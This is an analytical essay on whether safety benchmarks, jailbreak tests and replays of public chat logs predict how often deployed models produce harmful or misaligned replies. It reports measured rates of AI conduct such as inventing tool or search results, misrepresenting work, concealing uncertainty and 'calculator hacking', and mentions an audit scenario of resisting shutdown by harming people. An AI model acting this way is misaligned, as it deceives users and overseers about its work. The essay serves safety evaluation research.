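Zheng and colleagues counted each model's conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and how many of them included a reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. They also tested six of the models on their jailbreak benchmark of 50 conversations.

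| Model | Conversations in the log | With a flagged reply | Rate per 100,000 conversations | Failure rate on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 53 | 177 | 16% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 18 | 803 | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 94 | 1,240 | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 109 | 1,492 | 34% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 13,463 | 2,744 | 66% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 2,112 | 3,381 | 74% |

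The models rank in the same order in the log and on the benchmark, except that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 tie on the benchmark. The gap between those two in the log is small enough that it could easily be chance. For five of the models, the benchmark rate is 22 to 27 times the log rate, so dividing the benchmark rate by 24 would have given a decent estimate of how often each one produced flagged replies in the log. For Llama-2, the same calculation gives nearly four times the actual rate.

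This is surprisingly good for 50 prompts, but the comparison was easy because Zheng and colleagues drew the benchmark from the same log and used OpenAI's classifier to decide what counted as harmful in both. Llama-2 and Claude 2 differ by only one conversation on the benchmark. The benchmark used version 1.5 of Vicuna-13B, while the log's figures are given for "Vicuna-13B" without a version.

The benchmark's match with the rates per conversation may also be partly luck, because the models had different users. Users sent a flagged message in 5.0% of conversations with GPT-4 and 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they did, GPT-4 produced a flagged reply in about 30% of conversations and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 54%. GPT-4 has the higher rate across all conversations only because its users sent flagged messages more often. Vicuna-13B also produced flagged replies in more of these conversations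 than Alpaca-13B, at 85% against 69%, which reverses their order on the benchmark. Because the benchmark sends every model the same prompts, it should match these percentages better than it matches the rates across all conversations, but it matches them slightly worse.

Vicuna-33B, which has no benchmark score, produced a flagged reply in 21.6% of its conversations, nearly eight times Vicuna-13B's rate. When the request was flagged, the rates were much closer, at 95% for Vicuna-33B and 85% for Vicuna-13B. Almost all of the overall difference came from what Vicuna-33B's users asked for, so no test of the model alone could have predicted it.

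### How OpenAI set up its comparison

Williams and colleagues used a far larger sample, about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5 Thinking from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

They forecast GPT-5.4's behavior by replay. They had the model write the next reply in conversations sampled from GPT-5.2's traffic, and graders labelled each reply for the 20 categories of failure. The forecast for each category was the number of replies with that label per 100,000. After the release, they ran the same graders on GPT-5.4's real replies to get the production rate.

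Using the same graders for the forecast and the outcome makes the two comparable, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all hateful replies, the forecast and the measured production rate will both be half the true rate, so the forecast will look accurate.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out OpenAI's employees and all traffic from Codex, its coding agent, in addition to the exclusions described earlier, such as business accounts. The main results therefore apply to consumer chat.

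For comparison, they made forecasts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which cover nine of the 20 categories, all of them disallowed content. To predict direction, they checked whether the new model's test failure rate was higher or lower than the old one's. To predict a rate, they needed a conversion, which OpenAI's system cards don't provide. For each category they fitted

log *q* = α × log *x* + β

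where *x* is a model's test failure rate and *q* its production rate, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's test failure rate into the formula. With two unknowns and only three models, one odd result can bend the line badly. Still, this is more help than test scores usually get.

The ratio between forecast and outcome isn't meaningful when one of them is zero, so the researchers estimated each failure rate as (*K* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of failures in *N* replies. They then calculated the multiplicative error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller.

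### The direction of change

Across nine categories and three launches, Replay correctly predicted whether the production rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, and Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, Replay was right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. In the other 14, Replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

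It may not matter much if a test wrongly predicts the direction of a small change in the rate of harmful outputs. These rates vary so much from week to week that the measured direction can depend on which two weeks the researchers sampled.

Extremism accounts for three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted a tie each time, and the researchers counted a tie as wrong. The production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000. Leaving out extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts in 7. The two methods disagreed in only two of those cases, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion. But counting the ties as errors seems fair, because a test that can't detect a change in the harm it covers is flawed.

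The extremism test is probably small. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the later models score 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981 on it, which would match 4, 2 and 1 failures out of 53 prompts. A model that passes 53 independent prompts could still fail up to 5.5% of such prompts, at 95% confidence. The production counts are also small. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 amounts to about two replies and GPT-5.4's rate of 4.6 to about 32, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

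Challenging Prompts also predicted the wrong direction of change for violent wrongdoing, meaning help with violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the test failure rate rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The test failure rate also rose and the production rate fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but by smaller amounts.

Before GPT-5.2's release, both methods wrongly suggested that sexual content, OpenAI's most common type of disallowed content, would become less common. The test failure rate fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, and replay forecast a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000. The production rate instead rose by two thirds, from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

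### Comparing one harm with another

The table below shows GPT-5.4's results on Challenging Prompts, three forecasts of its production rates, and the rates the researchers measured. The "no change" forecast is GPT-5.2's production rate. Every column of numbers after the first is per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Test failure rate | Forecast from test | Forecast from replay | No change | Measured in use |
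|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
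| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Test failure rates overestimate harm in real use by very different factors. The test rate for violence is about 1,230 times the production rate, and the test rate for sexual content is about 60 times the production rate, so no single correction would fix both. Anyone using the test rates to set priorities would put violence well ahead of sexual content, because those rates don't account for how often people send each kind of request.

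Test failure rates and production rates still put the harms in a somewhat similar order. Sexual content and harassment rank near the top of both lists, and self-harm ranks near the bottom. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.50 for GPT-5, 0.58 for GPT-5.1, 0.39 for GPT-5.2 and 0.78 for GPT-5.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only nine harms, two unrelated lists would reach 0.6 about one time in twenty. The test scores probably contain some information about which harms are common, but I wouldn't use them to set priorities.

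The conversion formula fixes part of the problem because it uses each category's usual ratio from earlier models. For violence it gives 12.1, close to the measured 13.7. But where the model passed every prompt, the forecast was 16 times too low for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 times too low for extremism. When no model fails, the smoothed test failure rate is ½ ÷ (*N* + 1), so the extremism forecast depended on how many prompts each model received, not on how the models behaved.

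### Replay against assuming no change

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 60 replay forecasts correlated with production rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5x, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7.

A correlation like that is easy to get when failure rates range from 2 to 322 per 100,000, because any method that separates common failures from rare ones will do well. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that nothing would change. The median multiplicative error is about 1.5x for both.

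Williams and colleagues expected replay to win and registered that hypothesis in advance, along with their forecasts and scoring rule. If *K* of *N* replies showed a failure and the forecast rate was *p*, the forecast's score was

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

where lower is better. Common failures carry most of the weight. Forecasting half the true rate costs about a hundred times as much for a failure that happens 300 times per 100,000 as for one that happens three times.

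They tested whether replay's average advantage could be due to chance by reversing the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination. The *p*-value is the proportion of combinations in which the average was at least as favourable to replay as the observed one.

| Version of the analysis | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March 2026 | Better in 11 of 20 categories, *p* = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
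| Forecasts of 20 April | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| After corrections | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The researchers submitted the first version before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and submitted new forecasts in April, when the model had been in use for weeks. They say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after submitting the new forecasts.

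After seeing the results, the team found two errors. A bug had worsened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. Correcting both errors made replay compare less favorably. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts still has a *p*-value just under 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say this result isn't confirmatory because they changed the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The paper reports all three versions of the analysis.

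Replay failed to beat "no change" mostly because of two categories. It forecast 127.2 fabricated facts per 100,000, when GPT-5.2's rate was 267.7 and GPT-5.4's turned out to be 322.3. It also badly underestimated calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search). Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured replay, but the categories were registered in advance to prevent anyone from dropping inconvenient ones.

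Williams and colleagues also point out that replay's prediction was closer than a prediction of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Focusing on the categories that changed favours replay, because a prediction of no change has to be wrong there, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

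A better argument for replay is that it can predict an increase, which a forecast of "no change" never can. Deceptive claims about tools, such as invented search results, appeared in 65.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies. Replay forecast a rate of 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the measured rate was 206.8. Challenging Prompts doesn't cover this behaviour. For a company deciding whether to release a model, one correct warning of a threefold increase may make up for many mediocre forecasts in categories that hardly change.

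Replay was less useful as a warning about disallowed content. Its forecasts were too low in 8 of the 11 content categories. Across all 11, it forecast a total of 221.5 failures per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than the 241.6 for GPT-5.2. The measured total for GPT-5.4 was 311.5, 29% higher than for GPT-5.2.

Improving the simulation didn't help with every category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated before the release that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the company's harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast in April was 36.5, further from the measured rate of 63.4.

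### Where the forecasts went wrong

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. Replay gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, about a third of the production rate.

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by running GPT-5.4 on its own past traffic. The model and the conversations are the same, so any difference between those replies and its real ones must come from the simulation. To isolate the effect of changes in what people asked, they then compared GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's old conversations with its replies to its own conversations. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5x.

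They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live ChatGPT service, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a company has control over its own software, unlike its users' future requests. But the study covers similar models released a few months apart. A model with a striking new ability might attract requests that nobody sent to its predecessor, and the researchers caution that their results don't cover such a jump in ability.

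OpenAI also doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Replay simulates only one new reply per conversation, although longer simulations didn't improve the forecasts much in early experiments.

Replay can also reveal failures nobody has thought to test for, an advantage these error figures don't measure. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran an automated audit on replayed GPT-5.1 conversations, it found the behaviour, so they conclude that the audit would have caught it before release. This is only one example, and the failure was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate above about 3 per 100,000, and their audit of real conversations found none. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in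 the sample.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has used replay for both of the next releases, but the public can't yet see whether those forecasts were accurate. For GPT-5.5, the company changed its simulation so much afterwards that it considered a fair check infeasible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards.

OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model it released in July, with one of GPT-5.5, so that any bias shared by both would cancel out. It predicted two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, to about 0.07% of turns, and disallowed replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, to about 0.02%. OpenAI used a loose threshold for significance, at which one in ten unchanged categories would look changed by chance, and didn't correct for testing several categories at once.

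The Challenging Prompts scores for the same two models don't match the simulation's results. Sol's share of safe replies on sexual prompts was 94.8%, against 94.4% for GPT-5.5, so the test did not show the 40% increase. On gore, the new name for the violence category, safe replies fell from 80.0% to 70.8%, while the simulation found no significant change outside sexual content and mental health. If the test has 65 gore prompts, as its scores suggest, failures rose from 13 to 19, which could be chance. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models each failed on about 26 of the 65, which is harder to attribute to chance.

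Test scores can also change when the model hasn't. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, 86.8% of the model's replies to hate prompts were safe, and it scored 82.2% on harassment. In the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI merged the two tests, GPT-5.5 scores 100%. Renaming and merging the tests can't produce that result, so the prompts or the graders must have changed too. OpenAI warns readers against comparing scores from different cards. A score can also fall because of replies that the company's policies allow. GPT-5.4 had scored 94.3% on hate, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's lower score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies permit.

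### High scores and new prompts

Another problem with public test sets is that models may have seen the prompts in training. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, examined how well a model's score on a fixed leaderboard carries over to prompts it can't have seen. They had a language model write new harmful prompts based on documented AI incidents, checked that each was on topic and harmful, and tested 24 models on them. A second model judged whether each reply was safe.

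Five models that scored at least 93% on the fixed leaderboard gave safe replies to fewer than 70% of the new prompts.

| Model | Safe on the fixed leaderboard | Safe on the new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 97.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |

(The paper's main tables call two of these "Grok 4" and "Gemini 3", but its appendix shows that the researchers tested the smaller, faster versions.)

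The low scores don't prove that the models had memorised the old prompts, because the new prompts were also harder by design. During generation, a small panel of models tried each prompt, and the results were used to steer the generator towards prompts of the right difficulty. The final selection then gave the most weight to prompts on which models disagreed. Building the set this way spreads out the models' scores, which partly explains the low ones. Some models still did well. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest leaderboard score of the 14 models in the main comparison, 85.6%, but scored 99.1% on the new prompts.

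The change in the models' ranking is more informative than the drop in their scores. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was −0.016 between the fixed leaderboard's overall safety ranking and the ranking on new prompts.

Deniz and colleagues traced this to how the leaderboard calculates its average. Seven of the leaderboard's nine safety tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two measure whether its output contains harmful language. A model that refuses a lot does well on the refusal tests but can do badly on the language tests, so the two kinds of score partly cancel out. Using only the seven refusal tests raised τ to 0.670. Refusal scores on the old prompts could therefore predict the order of the models on new ones fairly well when they were not averaged with the language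 scores.

That agreement is still between two sets of artificial prompts, neither of which resembles ordinary traffic. The result is evidence that a near-perfect score on a public test poorly predicts performance on harder prompts of the same kind. The researchers had no production rates to compare with the scores, so how either score relates to harm in use remains an open question.

### Outside OpenAI

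No comparable check of a public benchmark against another company's production rates has turned up. OpenAI's study isn't one, because its Challenging Prompts are private and it didn't test whether AdvBench or HarmBench scores would have predicted OpenAI's production rates. Its replay of WildChat conversations used public prompts, but the production rates were again OpenAI's own. Williams and colleagues ask other companies to measure how well public data predicts the safety of their models.

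Benchmark authors could make it easier to check whether test scores predict harmful outputs after release. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed use the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure, and that benchmarks typically give a single number without a margin of error. They object to calling these shares probabilities, and they point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. They didn't test their own WildChat weighting against any company's production data.

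Anyone comparing scores with production rates would also have to decide whether to measure the model alone or the whole service, including its filters. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 without ChatGPT's filters, it failed on 7.5% of the extremism prompts. Its perfect score on *AIR-BENCH Live* came entirely from the API's filter.

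## How well old public logs stand in for today's private traffic

Replay works best with recent private conversations, which only the company that runs an assistant has. A university group, a regulator or a rival company has to replay a public log instead, most obviously WildChat, whose first release ends in May 2024. To use these forecasts, someone has to know how far off they tend to be. Forecasts that are typically off by 2x are usable estimates, but at 20x they show little more than that a failure sometimes happens.

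OpenAI can measure that error for its own models, and in June it published the only direct test so far.

### OpenAI's test

Williams and colleagues picked 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to every one. They graded these replies the same way they had graded ChatGPT's real ones, then compared the failure rates. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two of the same researchers, extended the test to GPT-5 and to o3, an older reasoning model. Its 19 categories are nearly the same as the first paper's 20, but they include biological risk and leave out evaluation awareness and the separate category for sexual content involving minors.

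| | Williams and colleagues (three models) | Sheahan and Carroll (five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average multiplicative error, WildChat | 2.44x | – |
| Average multiplicative error, recent private data | 1.75x | – |
| How often WildChat identified the better of two models | 63.9% | – |
| Correlation between forecast and production rates | Positive | 0.65 |
| Range containing 95% of forecasts | – | Within about 11x |
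| WildChat error on misaligned conduct, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5x | 3.6x |
| The same, reasoning hidden | 3.1x | 4.0x |

Williams and colleagues don't say which kind of average they report, but it is probably the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme misses. The geometric mean error of their 20 private-data forecasts for GPT-5.4 is 1.75x. The ordinary mean is 2.6x, mostly because of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking.

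Some of the 2.44x error has nothing to do with WildChat, because any replay differs a little from the live service. If that error is independent of the error from using old public conversations, the two combine roughly as

(ln 2.44)² = (ln 1.75)² + (ln *e*)²

where *e* is the error due to the log itself. This gives *e* ≈ 2.0, so using WildChat in place of recent private traffic would, on its own, put a typical forecast off by a factor of about two. That is a small penalty for a log so old. Sheahan and Carroll write that there was little reason to expect the method to work at all.

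The range of errors is less reassuring. If a forecast of 20 failures per 100,000 could be off by 11x in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220. For GPT-5.4, 17 of the 20 production rates fall in that range. Chance accounts for part of the spread in errors. If GPT-5.4 produced self-harm failures as often with WildChat's users as with ChatGPT's, 100,000 replays would contain about four on average, but a given sample could easily have one or eight. A larger sample would reduce this variation, and WildChat has ten times as many conversations as the researchers used.

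OpenAI has published GPT-5.2's production rates, which now allow a simpler forecast for its own models. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 gives a geometric mean error of 1.8x, which is lower than the average error of forecasts from WildChat. An outsider could use GPT-5.4's rates to forecast its successors in the same way. WildChat can still be used to find new failures, though. When GPT-5.1 replayed WildChat conversations, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to the one in ChatGPT, although the old conversations contained no examples of it.

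### Choosing between models

An outsider may care less about the exact rate than about which of two models is safer. Using WildChat to pick the safer model gave the right answer 63.9% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing (*p* = 0.0025), but it is a weak basis for choosing between two models on a single harm.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked their five models on each category, once by WildChat rates and once by production rates. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 across 18 categories. A correlation of 0.6 would result, for example, if the WildChat ranking swapped the best two models and put the middle one last. Such a ranking is still somewhat informative, especially when the same model ranks poorly in many categories.

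### Where the forecasts fail

Errors were largest in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agentic use: fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools, calculator hacking and claims of background work. They report errors about 37 times as large in these as in the other 13 categories.

A few enormous misses must produce the 37x figure, because it can't be the typical error in these six categories. They are six of the eight conduct categories, whose average error is only 3.6x, and a multiplicative error is never less than 1x, so the other two couldn't bring the average down that far. Also, 95% of all forecasts were within about 11x. The enormous misses may have occurred where a failure hardly ever appeared in one of the two samples, which would make the ratio explode. Still, errors in these categories were also significantly larger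 on a second measure that allows for chance at low rates, so the weakness is real even if the 37x exaggerates it.

The six categories also include the four most common failures in GPT-5.4's production data, and together they account for about three quarters of the failures the graders labelled. WildChat is therefore least reliable for the failures users meet most often. In 2023, GPT-3.5 answered questions from what it had learned in training, whereas ChatGPT today may search the web or run a calculation and then misreport the result.

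The test covers only light agentic use, because its production rates come from ChatGPT and leave out Codex, where a model may make hundreds of tool calls in a row. It is unknown how badly WildChat would predict a coding agent's failures, but there is no reason to expect it to do better than it did for ChatGPT.

WildChat's conversations are also short. About 67% of those sampled had two user turns or fewer, and 3% were a single greeting. Removing the greetings would raise the forecasts by only about 3%, but conversation length matters more. The 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged 6.0 turns per conversation, compared with 2.6 for WildChat's most active users, though the study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations.

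The researchers' sampling method probably made this worse. For private data, they chose user turns at random, which gives long conversations more weight. For WildChat, they chose conversations at random and replaced the last reply. Since 59% of WildChat conversations have one turn, about 59% of the replaced replies answered an opening message. Choosing turns at random would have lowered that to 39% at no extra cost and matched the method used for the private data, though whether it would have improved the forecasts is untested.

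### How use has moved away from the log

Conversations have changed in ways that choosing a different sample of old logs can't correct. In the donated histories, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with most of the increase after the release of GPT-4o. The earlier replies in a WildChat conversation came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so in a replay the new model continues an exchange that its own suggestions would have led in a different direction. The donors also used ChatGPT more for health and mental health, and more of them treated it as a companion. These changes could affect the emotional reliance category in particular.

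WildChat's mix of requests was changing too. Hicke and Tomlinson found that text generation grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of its tasks between spring 2023 and August 2024, while simple factual lookups fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. Chatterji and colleagues found the opposite trend in ChatGPT over the following year, with writing falling and information seeking rising. The two studies used different labels, so their percentages aren't comparable, but replaying WildChat's last few months may not approximate current ChatGPT use any better than replaying its first few.

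Hicke and Tomlinson advise caution about anything built from WildChat because its users are unusual. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since a log with the wrong mix of subjects can still give usable forecasts if the model's failures depend mostly on its general tendencies, such as overstating its confidence whatever the subject. The forecasts would be worse for failures that occur only with a particular kind of request.

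Repeated prompts are another source of error. WildChat contains many near-identical automated prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well models explain their own behaviour, groups those with the same first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a step like this. If one script's template made up 1% of a log and a model invented a tool result in a tenth of its replies to it, that template alone would add 100 failures per 100,000, more than GPT-5.2's production rate for lying about tools.

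### What outsiders lack besides the conversations

OpenAI's researchers used each model's reasoning to grade misaligned conduct. Most outsiders can't read that reasoning, so the researchers repeated the grading with it hidden. The average error rose from 2.5x to 3.1x for three models and from 3.6x to 4.0x for five. The three-model difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.115), but with so few models and categories, the test could easily miss a real effect.

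The average obscures a large loss for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts. Fabricated facts should have the same problem, since the definition depends on the reasoning contradicting the answer, and a grader who sees only the answer can judge only whether the statement is false. Hiding the reasoning makes no difference for disallowed content, which graders judge from the reply.

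The five-model averages are higher in both cases. If every model counted equally and the categories were the same, the conduct errors for o3 and GPT-5 would have to be roughly 5x or 6x to raise the average from 2.5x to 3.6x. An outsider testing a new model can't know in advance whether its errors will be like theirs or like the smaller ones of the other three models.

OpenAI also ran the replays with all its production safeguards, while outsiders usually reach a model through the API, which may not match the consumer product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which the same prompt got different replies from a bare model call and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the products personalise their answers. An outsider's error is therefore likely to be larger than the 2.44x that OpenAI measured.

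### Fifteen models and a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers through their APIs, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They gave the judge no list of categories, because companies have different rules about what a model may say. Each model's score was the share of its replies that the judge flagged.

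They compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which works very differently. Leike, an Anthropic researcher, describes the process in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026. One model receives a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing a shutdown that can be prevented only by harming people, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment.

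Eleven models appeared in both comparisons, one using ordinary requests from 2023 and the other using invented emergencies from 2025. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without choosing between them. Replaying WildChat conversations may measure a general tendency to behave well that carries over to dangerous situations. If so, replaying everyday chats, which takes few resources, would provide some evidence about extreme risks. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking provides much evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour.

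The size of the sample favours the second explanation. A failure that occurs ten times per 100,000 replies would appear about once in 10,000, so common faults must determine the WildChat ranking. Ranking the models again using only Petri's most serious scenarios could test this. If the agreement with WildChat disappeared, everyday faults would be the likelier cause of the original agreement.

Release dates could also explain much of the agreement. Leike's chart shows models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improving during 2025, and Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend over time. Two measures that both improve steadily will rank a mixture of old and new models alike, even if they measure different things. Comparing models released in the same month would be a harder test. (The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the chart from their release dates, so a few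 matches could be wrong.)

The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured the company's other models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. Replacing it with a judge based on o3 hardly changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.971 and only 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is also from OpenAI, so this check can't detect a bias that both judges share. A judge from Anthropic or Google would have been more informative.

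### Whether the result holds for other companies

Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may predict the behavior of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because its users were talking to older OpenAI models. When GPT-5.4 replays a conversation, it continues from its predecessors' replies, whereas Claude or Gemini would continue from a competitor's. Outsiders most need public logs for companies that publish no production rates, but nobody has measured the error in the resulting estimates for those companies. The 15-model comparison doesn't measure it either, because it only compares one artificial ranking with another.

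No replication or detailed reply from outside OpenAI seems to have appeared since June. Anthropic or Google could run the same test on their own traffic. Outsiders could do a partial check by replaying WildChat through the GPT-5.4 API and comparing the results with OpenAI's published rates, but they would need graders that apply OpenAI's definitions the way OpenAI does.

A newer log wouldn't necessarily represent today's private traffic better. *Worth the Wait?* reports that WildChat-4.8M includes conversations with GPT-4o and o1. But the log's later months are full of scripted traffic, and replaying the version without flagged conversations would probably underestimate how common sexual content is.

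Using public logs in place of private agent traffic looks feasible but would take more work. When Williams and colleagues replayed their coworkers' Codex sessions with simulated tools, GPT-5.4 failed at rates similar to the real ones. Their simulator could consult the project's code as it stood at the time, and outsiders could often recover that code for the GitHub sessions in *AgentLogs*. Outsiders would still need a company with private agent traffic to tell them how far off their forecasts of failure rates were.
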